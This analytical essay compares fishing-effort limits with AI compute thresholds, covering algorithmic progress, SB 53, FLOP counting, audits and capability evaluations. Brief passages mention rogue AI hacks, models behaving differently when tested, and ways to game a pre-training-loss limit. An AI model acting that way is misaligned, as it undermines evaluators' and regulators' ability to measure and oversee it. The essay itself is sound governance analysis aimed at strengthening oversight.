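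The closest test is in China, where American export controls restrict developers' access to advanced chips. Barnett expects these controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress there, since the chips already in the country are probably sufficient. Barnett traced 17 improvements in DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. However, companies tend to cite their own work, and nobody knows how many more improvements DeepSeek would have found with unlimited chips.

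Barnett suggests combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that includes Barnett, propose an international agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Restricting research is like banning the design of better fishing nets. It limits the substitute directly, but officials would have to judge what researchers are working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

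### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. In December, the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Substitution can explain only part of this, because other companies did not stop. The AI Futures Project is concerned with when anyone in a country reaches a given level of capability, so a delay at one company matters only if that company would have got there first. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of being first and its rivals continued as before, a six-week delay would postpone the expected date by at most three weeks, even without substitution. With a 25% chance, it would postpone the date by at most about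 ten days.

Some of the remaining delay would also disappear without any substitution. By January, Anthropic will have better methods than it had in November, and perhaps more chips, so the later run may be more productive. Most of those improvements were probably coming anyway. If the dangerous capability depends on a model several generations away, starting the next model late may not delay that capability for long.

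Substitution in the strict sense comes from reusing the chips and staff that pre-training would have occupied. Anthropic can use them for experiments, for further training of existing models or for serving customers. Only the first two make up for lost progress in capabilities. Forecasters could isolate their effect by running the same forecasting model twice, once with the freed chips used to improve capabilities and once with them idle, and comparing the dates. The published median alone shows that substitution recovered at most about 40 days, and possibly far fewer.

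Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and a company can use six weeks for that even if the industry reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as before. So the small effect also doesn't mean the delay failed.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a limit on a different input. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. As AI systems do more of that research, they become one of the main ways a company can make up for a late or smaller training run. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous model.

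## How better gear and better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A fixed limit can weaken even if no firm tries to get around it. Fishing gear and AI methods improve every year, so boats catch more fish in the same number of days and developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

Gear creep is growth in catchability. If it continues at a yearly rate g and the stock stays the same, a fixed number of fishing days catches

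catch after t years = first year's catch × (1 + g)^t

At 2% a year, the catch doubles in 35 years, because 1.02^35 is about 2. The fleet in the earlier example, which took 20,000 tonnes in 2,000 boat-days, would then take 40,000 tonnes in the same number of days. A real stock would shrink under that pressure, so the catch would rise by less. To hold the catch at 20,000 tonnes, the regulator would have to cut the days by about 2% every year, leaving 1,000 after 35 years.

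### Measuring gear creep

Catch per day depends on catchability and the number of fish, so a larger daily catch may come from better gear or more fish. Researchers can separate the two by dividing catch per day by an independent estimate of the stock, such as one from a research ship that tows the same net every year. They can also compare boats that fish the same waters at the same time with different equipment.

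In *The impact of global positioning systems and plotters on fishing power* (1998), Robins, Wang and Die compared boats in Australia's northern prawn fleet. Satellite navigation raised a boat's catch by about 4%, or by 7% if the boat also had a plotter, which draws its track on a screen. After three years with the equipment, the advantage reached 12%. Crews needed time to learn what the equipment could do, so a regulator who measured its effect in the first year would have underestimated it.

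Palomares and Pauly gathered more than 50 published estimates in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (2019) and concluded that fishing power grows by about 2% a year. An earlier review by Eigaard, Marchal and colleagues, *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* (2014), put the average at 3.2%. At that rate the catch per day doubles in 22 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Palomares and Pauly also found that studies covering only a few years tend to report faster growth than studies covering decades. Researchers probably study a fleet when it is adopting something new, while longer studies also include years of little change, which lower the average.

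Technology creep is easy to miss while it is happening. If catchability grows by 2% a year while the stock shrinks by 2%, catch per day stays almost flat and the fishery looks healthy. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) simulated the world's fisheries in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections of wild capture fisheries*. In the simulations, better technology under weak regulation kept catches and profits up for a time while fish stocks collapsed. Regulation had to become steadily more effective just to prevent overfishing.

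### Fishing days in the Faroe Islands

The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, have one of the longest records of limiting days at sea. The government introduced catch quotas for cod, haddock and saithe in 1994. Crews catch these species together, so a boat that had used up its cod quota had to stop fishing, throw cod away or misreport it. In June 1996, the government replaced the quotas with limits on fishing days.

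Officials used size and gear to sort boats into groups such as longliners, pair trawlers (two boats towing one net) and small coastal boats. Each group received a number of fishing days each year, which owners could trade within the group. Large single trawlers had no limit on days but had to stay out of coastal waters and keep within a bycatch limit for cod and haddock.

The target was an average fishing mortality of 0.45. Fishing mortality is a rate that acts continuously through the year, alongside natural deaths at a rate of roughly 0.2. At the combined rate of 0.65, the fleet takes 0.45/0.65 × (1 − e^−0.65), or about a third, of the fish each year.

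Jákupsstovu, Cruz and colleagues reviewed the policy's first ten years in *Effort regulation of the demersal fisheries at the Faroe Islands* (2007). Fishing mortality for cod had been higher than intended, and the stock fell to very low levels in the years around their review.

Better gear was not the only cause of rising catchability. Steingrund, Clementsen and Mouritsen (2009) found in *Higher food abundance reduces the catchability of cod* that cod on the Faroe Plateau take longline bait more readily when natural food is scarce. Catchability therefore rose in lean years, when the stock grew slowly and could least withstand heavier catches, and a fixed number of fishing days did not correct for this.

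Parliament set the number of fishing days each year and could have cut it further, but the limit stayed too loose for cod. Before each decision, it heard from scientists, who repeatedly called for less fishing, and from a fishing industry committee, which tended to resist. Every cut needed a vote against the interests of people who would lose income that year, and no formula reduced the days automatically as boats improved. The original allocation had also been so generous that some groups didn't use all their days, so part of each cut only removed unused days.

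### How fast algorithms improve

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, AI methods improve as much in one year as fishing gear does in 55 years at 2% a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 FLOP | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
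|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 4 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16 times | about 2 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 times | about 5 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it would mean reaching today's frontier with about a fortieth of the compute at which early versions of GPT-3 began to do arithmetic. But a regulator setting a limit for the next three years has to allow for at least the first two rows, which differ by a factor of nearly 40.

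The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and kinds of training. The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who looked only at pre-training in models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result as a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 each year.

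The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pre-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slopes vary widely between levels, with a weighted average of 60 times a year and a median of 16. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As in fishing, the short, eventful period produced the higher estimate.

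MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. A developer that is catching up can use much less compute through distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. The catch-up rate is the right one for judging a compute threshold because it determines how soon other developers can match a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. It is a poorer guide to how fast frontier capabilities would advance under a compute cap, since the leading developer has no stronger model to copy.

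The data are also poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and the models with reliable figures may not be typical. According to a reply in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the lack of data on proprietary models is a weakness, but it probably makes the estimate too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took the opposite approach, measuring how much capability rose at a fixed compute budget. Its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale, a sixteenfold spread. Epoch AI found error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year across the studies it collected. Its best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

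A harder problem is that some methods help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain is more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so this is a very long extrapolation.

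If it is roughly right, much of the apparent steady flow of inventions comes from spending more compute on a few old ones. A compute cap would then slow the creep in efficiency as well as limit the input, just as a limit on ship size would keep the best sonar out of use if it worked only on larger ships. A compute threshold would not slow the creep, because compute budgets could keep growing. Epoch AI doubts that greater compute fully explains the progress, since capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

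Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so it is unclear from these data how much of the change came from better methods.

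### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected that progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research.

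If so, the American threshold misses some of the models that legislators most wanted to cover. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone also left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. Pho (2026) likewise reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

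McCandlish gave no total for any model and published no accounting method, and "most" does not rule out that the largest models used far more. The first post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. These are the two models that the US government restricted in June, so the threshold may have worked for the cases that caused the most alarm.

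The method of counting could change the totals substantially. Chips run faster when they do arithmetic at lower precision, but in a plain count of operations, a low-precision multiplication counts the same as any other. If Anthropic trained a smaller Claude partly on the output of a larger one, the smaller model's total may leave out the compute used to train the larger. The statement is therefore a weak basis for choosing a limit, but it is better evidence that the current limit is too high, because Anthropic gave up a competitive secret to make an argument that would bring more of its own models under regulation.

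### Why a fixed threshold also covers too many models

As budgets grow, ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold, even though better algorithms let capable models stay under it. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the amount used to train frontier models at the time. Training budgets then grow fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. Two years later, frontier models use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a model that just crosses the threshold has only 4% of the frontier's compute. But a developer can now match the original frontier models with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the threshold. The law therefore covers models well behind the frontier but misses some that are as capable as the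 ones that prompted it.

In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation expects SB 53 to go wrong in both ways. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which is slower than any rate in the table above. At the faster rates, the problems it describes would appear sooner.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how many released models will cross various thresholds. It assumes that the world's total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of this goes into training released models. It then divides that share among large and small models in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

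| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Fixed thresholds cover more models each year, and the yearly increase keeps growing. A threshold tied to the largest model covers about 15 new models every year.

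The forecast of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP already looks too high. It expected 3 to 11 by the end of 2025 and at least 12 by the end of 2026, but CSIS could identify only three in May 2026. Secrecy may explain some of the gap. McCandlish's statement suggests another reason. If companies improve their models mainly by means other than more compute, a forecast based on compute growth will predict too many models above the threshold. Counts of models above 10^25 FLOP are harder to compare. Epoch AI had found about 30 in April 2025, more than CSIS found a year later, presumably because the two counted different kinds of model.

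### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. A draft federal bill uses the same figure, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says Anthropic wrote it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his October warning that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

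Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November and argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the proposed threshold is within a factor of ten of them. Sacks's point about cost still holds. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in computing by Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, and would now cost about half that at the rate of price decline they cite. Many start-ups can raise that much, and more will be able to every year.

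McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two figures. This is a guess, because Anthropic cannot see its competitors' data. Even if correct, it doesn't answer Sacks, since a company with billions in revenue can comply for ten models more easily than a start-up can for one.

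A revenue test like the one in the three state laws would resolve most of the objection, and Anthropic's recommendation also concerns large developers. But a small company with very good methods could then build a dangerous model under light supervision, much like the small boats that some governments left uncontrolled.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. That would match the American threshold, which Anthropic wants lowered to 10^25 because it worries about missing dangerous models. A higher European threshold would spare harmless models, but no single number can do that and also catch the dangerous ones for long.

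### Ways to update a limit

A legislature could schedule cuts in advance, which would let developers plan and spare officials a fight over each cut, but the right rate is hard to choose. If a fisheries regulator plans for creep of 2% a year and the actual rate is 3.2%, fishing pressure is about 4% too high after three years. If an AI regulator lowers a cap threefold each year and methods improve tenfold each year, developers have 37 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as intended after three years. If methods only double in efficiency each year, the cap is more than three times too strict after the same period.

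Scheduled cuts to a threshold would also cover more and more small developers. Lowering a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to a third of its level each year would bring it to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If prices kept falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a run that size would then cost about half a million dollars. Barnett warns that, with progress, a single consumer graphics chip could eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, at which point limits on compute would probably stop working.

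A threshold tied to the frontier keeps the workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a version in which the regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rules would apply to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would know the threshold for the current quarter, but perhaps not for a training run that lasts longer than that.

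But a relative threshold rises even when the danger doesn't fall. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it would be below the threshold. A relative threshold makes more sense for hacking, because defenders with newer models may already have fixed the flaws that an older model can find. The threshold also depends on the size of the largest training run, which companies usually keep secret. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exempt every competitor below that. A relative limit used as a cap would not control the pace of AI development, because it would rise as fast as the frontier.

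Officials with discretion can respond to evidence that a formula leaves out. The EU AI Act allows updates to its threshold but has no automatic formula for them. In California, the Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition that fits the purposes of the state's law, so a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP could well become California's too. The proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would be much quicker because it would make adjustments every quarter.

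In the Faroe Islands, scientists gave regular advice and parliament could act on it every year, but doing nothing was always the easiest choice, and it left the limit too loose. An AI law could reverse that default by making each cut to a cap take effect on schedule unless officials publish reasons for changing it. Inaction would then tighten the cap, and companies that wanted a higher cap would have to provide the evidence.

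Another approach is to limit a measurement that reflects better methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better pre-training methods lower the loss, so a developer using them would reach the limit sooner, as a crew with better nets fills its quota sooner.

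However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training of existing models could produce a superhuman AI researcher without any better pre-training. They also show that a company could cheat with a model that never writes the letter Z, which might be extremely capable but would have infinite measured loss.

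Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, but they would like it to restrict algorithmic progress as well, so that unused methods do not build up into the software overhang Lifland warned about. Barnett similarly thinks governments would probably have to restrict research as well as compute to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could perhaps keep track of the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly, but this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

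## What it costs to measure effort, catch, compute and capability

A regulator who limits fishing days has to know where each boat is and what gear it carries. Setting a catch quota requires knowing what each boat caught, including fish thrown overboard, and roughly how many fish were in the sea to begin with. Similarly, AI developers can calculate training compute from records they already keep, while finding out what a model can do takes experts, time and access to the model. Compute is usually cheaper to measure, but the count is less exact than a single number in a statute suggests.

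### Tracking boats and weighing fish

Officials who limit effort can track boats by satellite. A transmitter reports each boat's position at regular intervals, and the boat's speed and course show roughly when it was fishing. The track doesn't show how hard it fished. Squires and colleagues point out that boats fish for very different lengths of time in a day, and that a day also yields more on a larger boat or with a better skipper. The Faroe Islands dealt with this by estimating the fishing mortality caused by a day at sea for each group of boats.

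Officials who limit the catch can station inspectors at the docks. Alaska requires monitoring of every halibut landing, and *Characterizing preferences of fishermen to inform decision-making* reports very little illegal or unreported catch there, even though more than 1,000 boats take part. Dockside checks work less well where crews transfer fish to other ships at sea. Squires and colleagues cite this as one reason the Falkland Islands limit effort in their squid fishery.

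Inspectors on the dock also cannot count fish that crews threw back, which takes an observer or a camera on the boat. British Columbia's bottom trawlers have had full observer coverage since 1996, at the industry's expense, according to *Ethical reflections on the COVID-19 pandemic in the global seafood industry*. Few fleets have nearly as much coverage. Observers are expensive, and programmes that estimate discards often cover less than 1% of fishing activity, as van Helmond, Mortensen and colleagues (2019) note in *Electronic monitoring in fisheries*.

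Cameras are cheaper in the long run. In the European trials that van Helmond and colleagues reviewed, a system cost €9,000–10,000 to buy and install, lasted three to five years, and cost another €4,000–7,000 a year to run. That comes to €5,800–10,300 a year, or about €29–52 a day for a boat that fishes 200 days a year. Staff need to watch only a sample of the footage, because skippers don't know which hauls staff will check and so have a reason to report all of them accurately.

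The recordings vary in quality. One Dutch trial lost 35% of its data, and its problems included dirty lenses and hard drives that nobody replaced in time. In a Danish trial, camera faults affected only 0.7% of the catch processing chosen for review, but crew members, water drops or glare blocked the view in another 4.2%. Small fish are also hard to count on video, and another Danish trial underestimated discards of smaller fish by 32% compared with records made on board.

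Crews can help by laying fish out in front of the camera. In one Dutch trial, this added three minutes per haul for a single species, and van Helmond and colleagues calculate that doing it for every species under the EU's discard rules would take more than 12 extra hours per trip. A monitoring budget that covers only equipment and staff ashore omits this crew time.

A quota also requires a stock assessment. Scientists infer the size of a stock partly from how much the fleet's catch reduces it. Suppose a research ship's catch per tow falls by 20% after the fleet has taken 10,000 tonnes, and nothing else has changed. The stock was about 50,000 tonnes before the fleet fished it. If the true fall was 15%, it was about 67,000 tonnes, and if it was 25%, only 40,000. Small survey errors and unreported catches can therefore lead to large errors in the quota. Squires and colleagues call the absolute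 size of a stock notoriously difficult to estimate. Officials need a new estimate almost every year to set a quota, but they can set an effort limit with less frequent assessments.

### What fisheries spend on management

*Are fishery management upgrades worth the cost?* (Mangin, Costello and colleagues, 2018) collects estimates of what governments spend on administration, research and enforcement. The table gives this spending as a share of the value of the fish landed.

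| Where and when | Management cost as a share of landed value |
|---|---|
| Thailand, 1991–1999 | 0.7–1.6% |
| Namibia, 1994–1999 | 3.7–5.9% |
| 26 OECD countries, 1999 | 6% on average, from 0 to 70% |
| Iceland, Norway and Newfoundland, 1990s | 3–28% |
| Australia, the UK and the US | 7–30% |

In the 21 countries with complete figures, enforcement took about 40% of management spending, administration 33% and research 28%. A country that spent the OECD average of 6% of landed value and divided it this way would spend about 1.7% of landed value on stock assessments and other research. Countries that spend very little may be managing their fisheries badly, so their low spending doesn't show that good management can be cheap.

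Mangin and colleagues asked nine experts to estimate the relative costs of different types of rule. The experts thought that strong limits on fishing cost about 80% more than little or no control, and that catch shares cost another 25%. But the study combined effort controls and fleet-wide quotas into one category for its projections, so its main results don't show which is cheaper. Squires and colleagues argue that effort is often cheaper to monitor than catch, but they base this on how the two systems work and give no cost figures.

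The difference in cost may not matter much when a fishery is valuable. Mangin and colleagues estimate that moving all the fisheries in their database to catch shares would raise worldwide management costs from $8 billion to $15 billion a year by 2050, but would increase profits by about nine times the extra cost. A regulator with a small budget could still prefer the cheaper rule, because the profits go to boat owners, while in most countries taxpayers pay for management. Australia and several other countries recover some of the cost through fees on the industry.

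### Fishing with an observer aboard

*Factors affecting relative abundance of low-mobility fishing resources* compared records from observers on boats with interviews at landing sites for spiny lobster in the Galápagos Marine Reserve. After adjustment for other factors, catch per unit of effort was lower in the observers' records. The study suggests that fishers may work less freely and change their strategy when an observer is present. The gap could also arise if fishers exaggerate in interviews, or if the boats that accept observers are not typical.

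Changes in crews' behaviour under observation distort estimates most when observers cover few trips. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a year and observers go on 100 of them. Crews discard 200 kg of fish on each trip with an observer and 300 kg on each of the rest. Officials who multiply the observed average by 10,000 will estimate discards at 2,000 tonnes, when the true figure is 2,990 tonnes. Sending observers on another 100 trips would hardly improve the estimate, because crews would discard less on those trips too.

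Observer records can be useful even when they are biased. In a trawl fishery off north-western Australia, observers recorded dolphin deaths and captures at more than twice the rate in skippers' logbooks, according to *Patterns of Dolphin Bycatch in a North-Western Australian Trawl Fishery*. If skippers took extra care to avoid dolphins when an observer was aboard, the logbooks understated the deaths and captures by even more. The government had asked for observers on at least 22% of fishing effort, but coverage fell to 8% before the programme ended in late 2009.

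Cameras that record every trip remove the need to compare watched trips with unwatched ones. Van Helmond and colleagues report that some crews under full camera coverage avoided undersized fish more and discarded fewer low-value fish to make room for better ones. A regulator would welcome these changes because they applied to the whole year's fishing. But volunteers in these trials often received extra quota, so crews required to carry cameras may improve less.

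### Counting the operations in a training run

At about six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. An outsider who knows neither number can start from the hardware instead:

operations = chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time

If 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second run for 52 days at 40% of that speed, the result is also about 3.6 × 10^25. But the outsider probably has to guess the 40%. A guess of 30% would give 2.7 × 10^25, and 50% would give 4.5 × 10^25. All three totals are above the EU's threshold and below the American one, so an error of this size matters only for models close to a threshold.

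The choice of which operations to count can matter more. The definition published by the California Department of Technology includes a developer's later training of the model but doesn't mention discarded runs. If a developer trains four versions of a model with 4 × 10^25 operations each and releases the best, the total is 4 × 10^25 without the discarded runs and 1.6 × 10^26 with them. Only the larger total crosses California's threshold. The discarded versions added nothing to the released model's weights, but the developer may have needed them to learn how to train it.

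Synthetic data raises a similar question, because California's definition doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate the data counts towards the total for the model trained on it. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^25 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data. If the developer keeps only one draft in five, the total rises to 10^26.

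In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as learning from it, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the total if the model learns from every answer. If the model generates ten answers for each one it learns from, generation accounts for about three-quarters. Two developers could then do the same work and report totals that differ by a factor of about four if only one of them counts generation.

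California's rule is clearer when another company does the later fine-tuning. The state defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A start-up that makes small changes to another company's frontier model would therefore not become a frontier developer, even though the model it sells took more than 10^26 operations to train.

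### Checking a developer's figure

Regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

Cloud companies' billing records are the cheapest check, because the companies already collect them, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns or rents from another provider.

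Software can also identify AI training from the way a job uses power, memory and the network, with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate. But if training jobs are rare, most of the jobs it flags will be something else. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs are AI training, and the software makes mistakes 5% of the time in each direction. It will find nine or ten of the training jobs and wrongly flag about 50 others.

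Electricity meters give a cruder signal. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can produce similar readings.

The closest counterpart to a boat's satellite transmitter would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. On that estimate, even if work began in 2026, metering would not be widespread until the early 2030s.

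Larsen and Dean's proposed audit relies on company records and could start much sooner. It would support their cap on capabilities research, so it measures how a company divides its compute rather than how much went into one model. The company would log who ran each research job, when, on which chips, and with what code and data. The log would also link each job to any others it started, so an auditor could follow work that AI agents launched on their own. The links would also let the auditor add up the jobs behind a single model, if the law specified which jobs count.

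Lifland says an auditor must check both that the visible compute went where the company says it did and that no other compute exists. Sampling jobs helps only with the first check. Larsen and Dean propose that each report describe about 30 projects, sampled so that larger projects are more likely to appear. If 5% of the compute that a company classed as other work were really capabilities research, a report would have a 79% chance of including at least one such project. If it were 1%, the chance would be only 26%, though a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from its description.

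Larsen and Dean consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the audit's error to about 6% even under such pressure. That figure is a judgement about how well a proposed system would work. Nobody has measured the system's error in practice, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

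An error of 6% could still be serious for a tight cap. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research, under a 15% cap, might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. A 6% error in a model's training total would hardly matter for a threshold, because the totals for frontier models differ by far more than that.

### What a capability test involves

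To test a model for a dangerous ability, evaluators choose tasks that require it, give the model suitable tools, let it make several attempts and score the results. They also need a baseline for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays people to do the same tasks and rates each task by how long people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate.

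Models quickly become too capable for these tests. Most tasks behind METR's original measure took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

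Comparing models with humans costs more as the tasks get longer. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, three people attempt each one, and their time costs $100 an hour. Wages would come to $240,000 for eight-hour tasks and $810,000 for 27-hour tasks. A year later, when the tasks would have to take 270 hours, wages would reach $8.1 million, and each attempt would take nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Evaluators can reuse a test on many models, or use fewer tasks and accept a less precise result. But even $240,000 is far more than it costs to estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens.

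Some abilities also can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. This kind of test is probably closer to what a regulator needs to know about automated AI research, but it takes time from the few people qualified to judge the work.

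Outside evaluators depend on what a developer lets them see and publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR released that November, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers know that much of the support for them exists but cannot check it. A government inspector could have a legal right to see such evidence, but would still have to interpret it, and METR found that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

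### Why a low score proves little

A model that breaks into a well-protected system has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little time. Someone may later get better results from the same model.

Measured capability also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time and attempts are independent. Evaluators who let it try ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who lets it try 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. Evaluators can reduce this gap by running more attempts, but that costs more, and an attacker with a valuable target may still outspend them.

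The test itself may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified was once a leading measure of whether models could fix real software bugs, but OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to a September 2026 account by Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can make scores too high, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low.

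Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. A regulator can therefore treat a convincing success on new problems as strong evidence that a model has an ability, but needs several kinds of evidence to conclude that the model lacks it. So a capability limit costs more to apply to a model that appears safe than to one that is plainly dangerous.

### Compute and capability by California's criteria

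California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to aim for simple definitions that companies can apply early and that people other than the developer can verify.

Compute is the easiest measure to determine early, because developers estimate it before a large run anyway and so usually know whether they will cross a threshold. Reinforcement learning makes this less certain, because a company may decide months later to use much more of it on a successful model. Capability is known only once there is a model to test. However, the law's criterion is whether a company can tell before it begins "to train or deploy" a model, and a test after training could still give an answer before deployment. That would be too late for rules meant to protect the model's weights during training.

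Compute is also simpler to define than capability, provided that officials publish rules for counting discarded runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Without such rules, a compute total depends on several unstated choices about what to count. A capability definition would have to specify the tasks, tools, number of attempts and passing score, and officials would have to revise these as models improved.

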